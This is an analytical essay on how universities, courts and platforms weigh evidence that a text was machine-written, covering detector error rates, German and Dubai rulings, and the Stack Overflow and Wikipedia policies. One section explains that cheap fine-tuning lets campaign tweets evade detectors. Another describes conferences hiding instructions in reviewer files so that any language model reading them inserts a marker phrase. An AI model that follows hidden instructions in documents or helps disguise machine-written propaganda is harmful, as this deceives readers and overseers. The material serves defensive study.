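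The court gave particular weight to the dates of the examples. Passages with examples from 2023 sources were less polished, while one with an example from a 2019 source had the typical AI structure. AI programs at the time were trained on sources only up to about September 2021, so the pattern fits an applicant who had a chatbot write most of the essay and added the recent examples by hand.

The applicant had taken a three-year degree taught in English, finished in the top 1% of the class, and earned the highest possible mark in the writing section of a standard admissions test. The court answered that strong English would explain a good essay, but not one that was good in some places and clumsy in others. Another detector had not flagged anything suspicious, but the court gave this no weight because the finding against the applicant rested on the human review. It also noted that the applicant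 had produced no record of research and no file versions showing how the essay developed.

The applicant objected that human reviewers should not see the software's markings. This is a strong objection, because detectors tend to mark fluent, regular prose. If examiners know which passages are marked, finding those passages more fluent adds little evidence beyond the software's score. The dates of the examples are better evidence because they depend on a specific fact about the chatbots of 2023.

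The two cases also show that the typical pattern is flexible. In 2023, an essay was suspicious because it was too good throughout, and in 2024 because it was uneven. The court correctly replied that one case of cheating need not look like another. But letting examiners count more signs increases the number of honest essays that could show one, and nobody has measured how many do.

The court counted the examiners' experience in their favour. Their department had assessed about 1,850 essays since 2022, and the court estimated that they had dealt with 150 to 180 other suspected cases. However, examiners learn little from suspicions that nobody checks. In Milička and colleagues' experiment, readers who got no feedback on individual answers did not improve.

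Both decisions came in interim proceedings, where the applicants had to show a high probability of winning the main case in order to start their studies at once. The court's findings are therefore provisional.

On February 25, 2026, the administrative court in Kassel ruled against two students, one over a bachelor's thesis in computer science and the other over a master's term paper in administrative law. *Regeln für Hochschulprüfungen* (Brandstädter, 2026) reports that both failed and lost the right to any resit, so they could not finish their degrees. *Prüfungen und Abschlussarbeiten in Zeiten von KI*, Radcke's presentation on exam law at the University of Potsdam, quotes the signs that the court accepted as prima facie proof, including a striking gap between a student's oral and written performance, features typical of AI text, and the student's conduct afterwards. The term paper ruling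 is final. The thesis ruling was on appeal before Hesse's higher administrative court in June 2026, according to Schwarz.

The Berlin administrative court has since reached a similar result by weighing the evidence in the ordinary way, according to juspol's *KI in der Abschlussarbeit vor Gericht, zweiter Akt* (2026), an AI-assisted summary by a tutoring firm. A business student's thesis changed "Milliarden" (billions) in a German source to "Billionen" (trillions), which suggested that the text had been translated into English and back. It also translated the English "to compromise" with a German word that was wrong in that context. The student lost despite citing a detector that had classified the thesis as human-written.

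juspol describes these as errors that only a machine makes, which goes too far. People who translate from English into German also confuse "billion" with "Billion". The detour through English is more telling, because a student who reads a German source and writes in German has no reason to translate anything. It could also come from an English summary of the source or from translation software, so it supports a finding of machine use better than a finding that a chatbot wrote the thesis.

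### How much AI use a university has to prove

What a university must prove depends on its rule. According to the company Acurio, the Kassel court held that a student crosses the line "already with a single undeclared use of generative AI". In both Munich cases, the court likewise left open how much of the essay the applicant had written. Under such a rule, a university needs to show only that the student used a chatbot at some point. If the rule allows students to polish their text with a chatbot, the university has to show what the chatbot contributed, which is much harder from the text alone.

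Lawyers disagree on whether the rules must mention AI. juspol reports that the Berlin court considered a specific ban unnecessary, because a student who signs a declaration of independent work and then uses unauthorised help is cheating anyway. It also reports that a legal commentator takes the opposite view. In a case about an eighth-grade pupil's reading log, the administrative court in Hamburg (VG Hamburg, 2025) took the view, quoted by Schwarz, that ChatGPT is a permitted aid only if the school has expressly allowed it. Radcke, by contrast, advises examiners at Potsdam to state clearly which aids are allowed. Hochschule Stralsund (2026), a German university of applied sciences, treats unauthorised AI use as ordinary deception and cites Kassel for excluding students in serious cases.

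A clear rule also makes the evidence easier to interpret. If a course allows grammar correction but not rewriting, a panel can ask the student which of the two happened. If the rule is vague, a student may honestly deny "using AI" after accepting a program's suggested sentences, and the panel may take the denial for a lie.

### What the ombudsman for England and Wales expects

The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA) reviews complaints from students in England and Wales after their universities have decided them. In July 2025 it published its *Casework note* on AI and academic misconduct, with summaries of individual complaints. It had received few complaints about AI, almost all from students accused of misconduct. The OIA suggests that students may be less likely to complain when the university has responded with teaching instead of a heavy penalty.

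The OIA's position on proof is close to the formal position in Germany. The university has to prove its allegation on the balance of probability, and the student does not have to disprove it. But the OIA describes no equivalent of prima facie proof, in which a typical pattern leaves the student to establish an unusual explanation. It expects decision-makers to consider a range of evidence and to understand the strengths and limits of detection software.

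According to the note, the university should also explain in writing what the student may have done wrong and why it thinks so. Before any meeting, it should provide all the relevant evidence, including the detector's report, and say whether it suspects the whole text or only part of it. Adelphi and TUM would both have had trouble doing all of this. The applicant in the first Munich case complained of learning the reasons only by inspecting the court file. In the second, TUM wrote its reasoned assessment only after the court had asked for it, and attributed the delay to the number of applicants. The Munich court could disregard such flaws because it was deciding only whether the applicant had a right to a place.

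Showing a student early on which passages the software marked helps the panel as well as the student. The student can explain how those passages came about while the notes still exist and they still remember the work.

The OIA asks universities to consider whether their assumptions about AI use are biased against a student's writing style, which may reflect a disability, a communication difference or writing in a second language. These factors may also have affected whether the student understood the rules. In the 2023 Munich case, the examiners treated error-free English as suspicious because it was unusual among applicants, and the court found that five months abroad did not explain it. An examiner who expects second-language writers to make mistakes will be suspicious of those who write without errors, even if they did so through skill or paid proofreading.

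### False references

Fabricated references are among the best evidence in misconduct cases, because anyone can check them. *AI controversy costs Dubai student his place in master's programme* (Ali, 2026) describes a case about a student's thesis in international dispute resolution law. An investigator concluded in February 2024 that the student had generated parts of it with AI and copied other parts without acknowledgement, and the university dismissed him. He sued, arguing that detection software was too unreliable to prove misconduct. An expert appointed by the appeal court found that the thesis cited some court rulings that did not exist and described others incorrectly.

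Dubai's Court of Cassation rejected the student's final appeal on October 29, 2026. It held that doubts about detectors did not invalidate the other evidence, and that the false references were enough to support a finding of misconduct. On this reasoning, a university does not have to prove whether a chatbot or the student invented a judgment cited in a thesis, because the citation misleads readers either way. A legal consultant quoted by Ali similarly said that using AI in research is not misconduct in itself, but submitting its output unchecked can be.

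False references are weaker evidence when the charge is AI use, because people also copy citations from other papers without reading them and get page numbers and years wrong. These habits explain a wrong page number much better than an invented court case with a plausible name and date. Radcke calls missing or mismatched sources a typical AI error "so far", and a student can remove them by checking each reference. The absence of false references is therefore poor evidence that a student did not use a chatbot.

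### Earlier work

Comparing a suspicious text with the student's other work can reveal a difference that a stranger would miss. In the Hamburg case, the teacher noticed that parts of the reading log used grammar and expressions well above the pupil's level. A class test on the same subject contained many grammar and spelling mistakes. The pupil then admitted using ChatGPT, so the comparison was right in this case.

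Honest pupils also do better on homework than on class tests, because they have more time, less pressure and access to a dictionary. Comparing the two therefore requires a sense of how large that gap normally is, which a teacher could get from the rest of the class. In the first Munich case, the comparison used only one earlier essay, which could not show how much the applicant's writing varied. The applicant had written it a year before and had since finished another year of study or work.

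The OIA advises universities to tell students which earlier pieces they are using for comparison, so that the student can explain how the approach differed. The student might have had more time, known the topic better or had help from a tutor. The university should also make sure that the earlier work is the student's own. If the student used a chatbot for last year's essays, a match with them doesn't show that the student wrote the new one.

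### Drafts and version history

A version history that shows an essay growing over several days, with false starts and rewritten paragraphs, is good evidence for the student. It is not conclusive, since someone can retype a chatbot's answer slowly and edit it along the way. The OIA suggests that universities ask explicitly for notes and drafts. When a university relies on a file's metadata, such as its creation time, it should explain what it thinks the metadata shows and let the student respond. A student whose file was created an hour before the deadline may have pasted in a chatbot's essay, or copied their own finished draft into a clean document.

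Missing drafts are stronger evidence of chatbot use if students knew that they should keep them. As an invented example, suppose that 80% of students who hand in a chatbot's essay have no version history. If the course required everyone to keep one and 95% of honest students did so, a missing history is 16 times as likely for a student who used a chatbot as for an honest one (0.80/0.05). If the course never mentioned it and 60% of honest students have none, it is only 1.3 times as likely (0.80/0.60). The second situation is the more common one when a university asks for drafts only after an accusation.

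For this reason the Munich court's remark about missing file versions calls for caution. Missing versions are weak evidence against an applicant whom nobody had told to keep them. They mattered in that case only because the court had already accepted the typical pattern and was looking for facts that might offer another explanation. Students who could face prima facie proof would do well to keep every version, and universities that want to use drafts as evidence should require them in advance.

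### Oral examination

An oral examination, or viva, tests whether students understand what they submitted. The OIA says students should know that the questions will be about the content of the assessment. A student who cannot explain an essay's main argument, or why it cites a particular source, gives the panel evidence that a detection score cannot. The Kassel court accepted a striking gap between oral and written performance as one sign of cheating.

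This evidence weakens with time, and the OIA says that universities should usually take account of how long ago the student finished the work. Suppose that a week after submission, 95% of students who wrote their own essay can explain it, and so can 50% of those who handed in a chatbot's. Failing the viva then has a likelihood ratio of 0.50/0.05, or 10. Six months later, the figures might be 70% and 30%, and the ratio falls to 0.70/0.30, or 2.3. These numbers are again invented, but honest students' memories will fade, so a slow procedure makes the viva less useful. False references don't have this problem. The expert in the Dubai case examined the thesis more than a year after the accusation and could still check every source.

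A viva also measures understanding, which is related to authorship but not the same thing. A student can study a chatbot's essay well enough to defend it, and one who used a chatbot only to polish the wording will know the content well. Nervousness, speaking in a second language or a communication difference can make an honest student do badly. Newby met his professor 13 days after submitting the essay, soon enough for useful questions about its content, but the court's account of the meeting mentions only the question of whether he had used AI.

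In the Berlin case, the student never had the oral examination that normally follows a thesis, because both examiners had already failed the written part. This was consistent with the rules, but the examiners lost a chance to test the suspicion. Radcke recommends an oral component for every term paper and thesis. When every student has one, it takes place soon after submission and without prior suspicion, and examiners learn how well honest students usually answer.

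### How universities use detector scores

Universities differ in how they use detector scores, even within one country. Brandstädter writes that in Germany each university decides for itself how to handle AI, and few have clear rules. Radcke tells examiners at Potsdam that software can help discover cheating and strengthen other signs of it, but is not yet evidence in its own right. At Adelphi, the charge was based mainly on a detector score. Minnesota's panel had a score but reached its finding without relying on one.

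The 2024 ruling's description of TUM's practice is the most detailed example of a university using a detector for screening. The software scores every admissions essay, two examiners then judge it, and the university rejects nobody on the score alone. In the court's view, European data protection law, which restricts fully automated decisions about people, would require human review in any case. Since the university introduced the software, an average of 10% to 15% of essays had scored above 30%. The examiners found this result probably correct in almost all cases. Below 30%, they generally found too little evidence to reject an applicant.

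If the software gave 1% of human essays a score above 30%, at most about one in ten flags would be false, or one in 15 if 15% of essays were flagged. But the 1% is the manufacturer's figure, and many of these applicants write English as a second language. If the true rate for them were 5%, up to half of the flags could be false.

The examiners' near-total agreement with the software could mean that both are accurate, or that the review corrects very few mistakes. Suppose the software wrongly flags ten of 1,000 honest applicants. If the examiners judged the essays without knowing the scores, and mistook 36% of human texts for AI, as lecturers did in Fiedler and Döpke's study, they would wrongly confirm about four of the ten. Examiners who confirm almost every flag would wrongly reject nearly all ten. A blind review that included essays from before ChatGPT would show which explanation is right.

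## Evidence in platform moderation

A platform moderator may have only a 30-word post from an account with a made-up name, and thousands more posts to review. A university panel, by contrast, knows who handed in an essay, can ask that person for drafts, and usually has weeks to decide. Platforms also have a wider range of sanctions, from labeling a post or ranking it lower to deleting it or suspending or banning the account. Wrongly deleting one comment does little harm, but someone wrongly banned can lose an audience or an income.

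Many platforms let their communities set the rules on AI use. Volunteers moderate Reddit's forums, and *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing* (2023) found that 20% of 800 popular forums had such rules.

### False flags per day

Suppose a platform receives one million short posts a day, and language models wrote 5% of them. Its detector catches 80% of the machine posts and wrongly flags 2% of the human ones. That error rate is within the range that Jabarian and Imas measured for Pangram and GPTZero on passages under 50 words.

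| Who wrote the posts | Posts per day | Flagged per day |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 50,000 | 40,000 |
| People | 950,000 | 19,000 |

About a third of the 59,000 flags are false. If a moderator needs two minutes to check each flag, the platform needs almost 2,000 hours of work a day, or about 250 people on eight-hour shifts. They may not be able to correct the detector's mistakes, since even Wang and colleagues' specialist reader scored at chance on Arabic tweets.

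To wrongly flag at most 100 human posts a day, the platform would need a false positive rate of about one in 9,500. Showing that a detector is that accurate would require testing it on about 28,500 independent human posts without a single flag.

### Tweets from fine-tuned models

The example assumes that the detector catches most machine posts, but anyone running a propaganda campaign can cheaply make that false. Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025), in *When Detection Fails*, had four language models from OpenAI and Meta write tweets on 11 disputed topics, such as Brexit and abortion, and compared these with human tweets from before March 2022. They also fine-tuned the models, training them further on up to 2,000 unrelated human tweets. This cost between 3 cents and $26 per model and took at most three hours.

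The table shows how often each judge was right about tweets by GPT-4o, before and after fine-tuning on 2,000 tweets. Half of the tweets in the software tests were written by humans, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Judge | Ordinary GPT-4o | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on the same model's tweets | 99.9% | 71.6% |
| GPTZero | 94.5% | 49.4% |
| Binoculars, default threshold | 56.9% | 49.9% |
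| 250 paid online workers | 61.2% | 53.9% |

No platform could expect to match the classifier in the first row, because a campaign would keep its fine-tuned model private. Classifiers trained on tweets from the ordinary models were right only 50% to 56% of the time on tweets from the fine-tuned models. Ordinary GPT-4o wrote longer tweets than people do, with far more emojis and fewer links and mentions of other users. Fine-tuning removed most of these differences.

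GPTZero's 49.4% accuracy probably means that it labeled almost every tweet human. Its accuracy was 97.1% in the test with tweets by the ordinary GPT-4o mini, so it must have wrongly flagged less than 6% of the human tweets there. If it did equally well on the human tweets in the other test, it must have missed at least 95% of the fine-tuned model's tweets. In the example above, a detector that caught only 5% of machine posts would correctly flag 2,500 posts a day and still wrongly flag 19,000.

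These results come from 2024 models and tweets written in a laboratory, not from a real campaign. Dawkins and colleagues expect detectors to do better on sites with longer posts, such as Reddit. They advise investigators to consider the text alongside evidence about the account, such as its name, photo and posting frequency, and signs that groups of accounts act together.

### Stack Overflow's ban and the 2023 dispute

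Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, banned AI-written posts on December 5, 2022, five days after ChatGPT's release. The July 2026 version of the ban, *Policy* (2026), also prohibits users from having a chatbot reword answers they wrote themselves, and exempts only the text on users' own profiles.

Stack Overflow banned ChatGPT's answers because they took too much work to check. They were often wrong but looked plausible, and anyone could produce one in seconds, while an expert might have to read it carefully to find the mistake. Thousands of these answers overwhelmed the site's volunteers. Moderators therefore act against users as well as posts, even when a post would otherwise be acceptable. The ban applies to anyone "believed to have used" these tools, but it does not define what evidence that belief requires.

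A dispute over evidence led to a moderator strike in 2023. On May 29, Stack Exchange (2023), the company that runs Stack Overflow and its sister sites, told its volunteer moderators to stop using detectors as evidence and to stop suspending users for AI-generated content in general. The company had run detectors on posts from before ChatGPT's release, and they wrongly flagged 32% of them (±6 percentage points). Counting a post as AI if either of two detectors flagged it raised the error rate to about 50%, while requiring both to agree lowered it to about 12%. These rates are close to the 54% and 10% expected if the detectors' errors were unrelated, so requiring agreement helped, but 12% was still far too high for suspensions.

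Stack Exchange also reported that users in Pakistan received 3.6 times as many suspensions for AI use as their share of participation would predict, compared with 1.75 times for users in India and 0.6 times for users in the United States. The company attributed these differences to detectors' errors on second-language writing. Commenters objected that AI use might differ between countries. The company could have tested its explanation by comparing the detectors' errors by country on posts from before ChatGPT, but the policy contains no such comparison.

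Under the May policy, the company accepted only a user's voluntary admission or phrases obviously copied from ChatGPT as proof of AI use. Such phrases included mentions of the model's knowledge cutoff date. Moderators could still suspend people who repeatedly posted poor answers, as long as they gave quality as the reason.

Moderators went on strike in June. According to IT Brew's *Stack Overflow moderators strike after being told to let the ChatGPT flow* (2023), they insisted that detectors had never played a large role in their decisions. A strike post on Server Fault (2023), a sister site, also denied that any automated detector had been a primary factor on Stack Overflow. If that is right, the 32% error rate is weak evidence of how many suspensions were wrong. But the moderators' own judgment may not have been better, and the company suspected that the detectors' mistakes had shaped it.

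In August 2023 Stack Exchange and its moderators reached a settlement that let moderators remove a post if it showed one strong indicator of AI use (a sign that practically never occurs in human writing) or several weaker ones. Users would first get a warning and be suspended only if they continued. The company would also test how well moderators recognise AI text.

Several weak indicators add up to strong evidence only if they are independent. Users cannot check whether they are, because the list of indicators is secret. Moderators feared that users would learn to avoid the indicators. Under Stack Exchange's interim policy, moderators did not have to record their grounds for each action but had to be able to state them if staff asked. This lets staff correct a moderator's mistake, but an accused user who doesn't know which indicator counted has a harder time pointing the mistake out.

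### Wikipedia's telltale signs

In August 2025, the volunteer editors of English Wikipedia adopted a rule for deleting AI-generated articles that does not require an AI detector. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* reports that an administrator may quickly delete such an article if it meets certain criteria. According to Wikipedia's guide to signs of AI writing, the rule relies on three indicators. One is text meant for the chatbot's user, such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on". The other two concern citations, for example to sources that do not exist or have nothing to do with the subject.

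The rule covers pages that a language model generated "without human review", and these signs are good evidence that nobody reviewed the page. Someone who leaves a chatbot's greeting in an article has not read it carefully. A page with invented references is just as unreliable if a person wrote it, so a mistake about authorship matters less. But anyone can delete the greeting and check the references, so the rule catches only careless users.

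Wikipedia does not allow speedy deletion based on style alone. In March 2026 its editors banned the use of language models to generate or rewrite articles. Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, reports that editors may still use one to suggest refinements to their own writing. According to Information Age's *Wikipedia bans AI generated articles*, the policy also requires more than style to justify a sanction, because some people write like language models. It directs editors to check whether the text meets Wikipedia's content rules and to look at the person's recent edits.

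Wikipedia's AI Cleanup guide advises editors to use the site's public record of changes to find when a suspicious passage was added. If it was added before 2023, AI almost certainly did not write it, which the guide says is the case "startlingly often". The check takes little effort and can clear an innocent editor completely. The guide allows detectors for sorting through dozens of suspected edits, but never as the only evidence for an accusation.

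The share of an expert reader's AI tags that are false depends on how many of the pages they read were AI-written. The same guide is therefore wrong that an expert who is right 90% of the time and tags ten pages as AI has probably made one false accusation. For a reader as accurate as Russell and colleagues' average expert, more than half of the tags would be false if 5% of the pages were AI-written, but about 6% would be false if half were.

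Wikipedia requires less evidence about a single passage when the person who added it has a record of likely AI use. Its guideline *Presumptive removal of AI-generated content* lets editors undo a person's contributions without reviewing each one if the edits match, in timing and pattern, others that were very likely AI-generated. The person must also be blocked for AI use or inactive, must have admitted using AI and agreed to the cleanup, or must be someone whose edits other editors have agreed to remove. A blocked editor must first have had time to appeal, usually about a week.

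If a person is known to have used AI, a similar edit they made in the same weeks is more likely to be AI-written too. Some human-written edits will still be removed, but the guideline makes them easy to restore. The editor who removes the text should link to the discussion that justifies the removal, and any other editor may restore the text after checking its content and sources, without anyone having to prove who wrote it.

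### Conferences and preprint servers

Scientific venues handle fewer and longer texts than social media sites, which makes detection easier. Suppose a conference receives 20,000 reviews and language models wrote 10% of them. At the error rates that Saha, Juneja and colleagues measured for Fast-DetectGPT on reviews by newer models, the conference would catch about 1,440 of the 2,000 machine reviews and wrongly flag 36 of the 18,000 human ones.

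A detector's flag is evidence of a violation only if the conference bans AI writing altogether. If reviewers may polish their own text with a chatbot, a flag doesn't show whether they broke the rule, and Saha and colleagues conclude that such policies are currently unenforceable. The harm from a false flag also depends on the sanction. Discarding the review wastes an honest reviewer's work, whereas rejecting the reviewer's own paper could damage their career.

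A conference can also hide an instruction in the file it sends to reviewers, telling any language model that reads the file to include a particular phrase in its review. If the organisers draw that phrase at random from a list of 1,000 unusual ones, and an honest review contains at most one phrase from the list, the chance of a false match is at most one in 1,000. A second phrase drawn the same way from a separate list lowers this to at most one in a million. As with a watermark, the organisers can calculate the false positive rate because they made the random choice themselves. A reviewer who notices the instruction can delete it. A match proves only that a model's words ended up in the review, and the reviewer may still have read the paper.

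Preprint servers, which publish papers before peer review, face a similar choice. At the false positive rate that Nakajima and Mizuno found for Pangram, a server with 20,000 submissions a month would expect about four false flags a month, although the true rate could be high enough to produce 19. People could check that many, but Pangram also missed most of the abstracts written by one recent model. One social science server does not defer to automated systems and relies on its moderators' judgment. Its moderators can consider what a paper claims and cites, but their error rate can't be known without testing them.

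### Readers who accuse books

Some Amazon customers say in reviews that they suspect a book was written by AI. In *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, Victor Dibia used a language model to analyse 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 bestselling books, collected in early 2026. The model found suspicions of AI authorship in 38 reviews, but two of these made no such claim. These suspicions appeared in 35% of the low-star reviews of books about generative AI, but in no more than 6% of those in any other category, such as gardening or American history.

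| Main evidence in the review | Reviews |
|---|---|
| Style of the prose | 8 |
| None given | 7 |
| Shallow or generic content | 7 |
| Poor writing | 4 |
| Visible AI output, such as generated images | 4 |
| An author who seems not to exist | 3 |
| Factual errors | 2 |
| Unlike the author's other work | 1 |

Only the seven reviews that mention visible AI output or a missing author cite evidence that would be hard to explain if a person had written and produced the book. Bad writing and shallow content existed long before ChatGPT, and two reviewers accused books published before its release, in 2018 and 2019, of being written by AI. Some reviewers took grammatical mistakes as a sign of AI, although Russell and colleagues' experts associated small errors with human writers.

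The subject of a book also affects how readers explain its faults. Among reviews that complained strongly of shallow content, 13% of those for books about AI also blamed AI, compared with 4% of those for books on non-technical subjects. Books about AI may contain more AI text, so this difference does not prove that the readers were wrong.

Dibia suggests that platforms look for books that several independent reviewers accuse of being machine-written, citing concrete evidence. Eight books drew two or more accusations, and for four of them reviewers cited evidence such as a nonexistent author. Such accusations are a better signal than a single complaint, but customers can read each other's reviews, and a rival author could organise a group of accusers. A platform could use these reports to choose which books its staff examine, then check the author's identity itself.

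Since September 2023, Amazon has required authors who use its self-publishing service to disclose AI-generated content, but it does not show these disclosures to shoppers. According to Dibia, the rule relies on self-reporting. An author who lies therefore risks little unless someone else produces evidence.

### Estimating a share without accusing anyone

A platform may want to know how much of its content comes from language models without judging any particular post. This is an easier problem, because false flags and missed texts can be corrected for in the total. If *D* is the detection rate and *F* the false positive rate, then

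share of machine texts = (share flagged − *F*) / (*D* − *F*).

Suppose a detector flags 10% of a forum's posts, catches 80% of machine-written posts and wrongly flags 2% of human ones. The estimated share of machine-written posts is then (0.10 − 0.02)/(0.80 − 0.02), or about 10%. This estimate can be accurate even if the detector misclassifies thousands of individual posts.

The estimate is only as accurate as the detector's two error rates. If some users have fine-tuned models and the detector actually catches 40% of machine-written posts, the true share is 21%. If the false positive rate is 5% instead of 2%, the share is under 7%. Word counts give another estimate. If a word appears in 1% of human posts and 21% of machine posts, and 3% of the posts in a collection contain it, about 10% of the collection is machine-written. This method fails if people start using the word more often, as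 they may after reading a lot of chatbot prose.

Dibia cites research estimating that more than half of books released in 2025 contained AI text. That estimate depends on a detector, and the same paper reports that leading detectors flagged 97% of literary prose that a model wrote from a direct prompt, but 3% of that from a model fine-tuned on an author's works. If many authors use fine-tuned models, the true share of AI books is higher than the estimate.

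Estimates like these can help a platform decide how many moderators it needs or whether a new rule has had any effect. They are not evidence against a particular user, except that they provide a base rate.

### When conduct is the better question

Many of the harms that platforms worry about do not depend on who wrote the words. Dawkins and colleagues discuss astroturfing, in which a few people create the appearance of wide public support. The posts mislead readers about how many people hold an opinion, whether or not the opinion is false. A hundred fake accounts posting a hired writer's slogans deceive readers as much as a hundred posting a chatbot's. A rule against fake accounts covers both, and investigators can prove a breach from shared logins, identical posting times and accounts created together. A detector of machine-written text would miss the hired writer and flag a genuine supporter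 who used a chatbot to write better English.

The same applies to spam, invented references and fake product reviews. A platform can check whether a reviewer bought the product, which is more useful than knowing whether they wrote the review themselves. Moderators of the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, chose a policy on AI text between a ban based on detectors and leaving everything to readers' votes.

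Stack Overflow makes the best argument against judging only conduct or quality. If an answer takes seconds to generate and an expert half an hour to check, a site that judges each answer on its merits will not have enough experts. A ban on AI answers then lets moderators remove them without checking their quality, and it also discourages people from posting them. Enforcing the ban requires evidence of authorship that takes less work to get than a judgment of quality, and a detector with a 32% false positive rate does not provide it. Limiting how often new users can post might reduce the volume without anyone having to judge authorship.

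Authorship matters more when readers want a particular person's experience or judgment, as in a peer review or an account of living with an illness. Even then, the platform has to decide whether readers lose anything when the writer used a chatbot only to correct the grammar.

### Matching the sanction to the evidence

Because platforms have a range of sanctions, they can respond to weak evidence with measures that do little harm and reserve bans for strong evidence. The table shows one way to do this.

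| Evidence | Suitable response |
|---|---|
| One detector score, or one reader's impression of the style | A moderator looks at the post; no action against the user |
| Several independent signs in one post | A question to the user, or a temporary hold |
| Chatbot phrases left in the text, or invented references | Removal with reasons, and a warning |
| Further clear cases after a warning, or a proven network of fake accounts | Suspension or a ban, which a person decides and the user can appeal |

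A warning is especially useful because many people do not know the rule, and someone who ignores a warning can hardly claim ignorance later. According to data from Stack Overflow's moderators, a significant share of the users they had warned or suspended did not know the rule. Stack Exchange promised a notice that would appear when someone pasted text into an answer. In September 2026, English Wikipedia introduced a similar prompt for editors who paste text containing a chatbot's metadata.

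A public "suspected AI" label can harm an innocent writer, even though it seems the mildest sanction. Dibia cites 13 experiments in which people trusted work less after learning that AI had helped to produce it. Counting flags is also risky because false ones accumulate the more a person posts, so banning people after three flags would ban active honest users. Each further case in the last row of the table should therefore rest on clear signs, not on more scores from the same detector.

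In the European Union, Article 17 of the Digital Services Act gives users some protection against such mistakes. A service that hosts users' content must give a user reasons when it restricts their content or account because the content is illegal or breaks its terms. This covers deletion, lower ranking, suspended payments, and suspended or closed accounts. The service must state the facts it relied on, which rule it says the user broke, and whether it used automated means to find the content or make the decision. Deceptive high-volume commercial content, which includes much ordinary spam, is exempt.

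Article 20 requires online platforms, except those run by small companies, to accept complaints free of charge for at least six months after a decision. Qualified staff must supervise the outcome, so a platform may not leave the appeal entirely to software, for example by rerunning the same detector. Under Article 21 a user can also take the dispute to a certified outside body, but the body's decision does not bind the platform.

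These duties are hard to meet if a platform keeps all its indicators secret. The platform must give reasons specific enough for the user to contest, so "our systems detected AI" would probably not be enough. It could keep its full list private and still tell the user that the post cited two papers that do not exist. A score alone would be harder to explain because it gives the user nothing to check.

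The Act does not set a maximum error rate or a standard of proof for AI detection. A platform that bans AI text can act on a weak flag as long as it gives reasons, handles complaints properly and applies its terms in a diligent, objective and proportionate way, as Article 14 requires. Article 17 does not list labels among the restrictions that require reasons, so a writer whose post keeps its ranking but carries a wrong "AI" label may never learn why.
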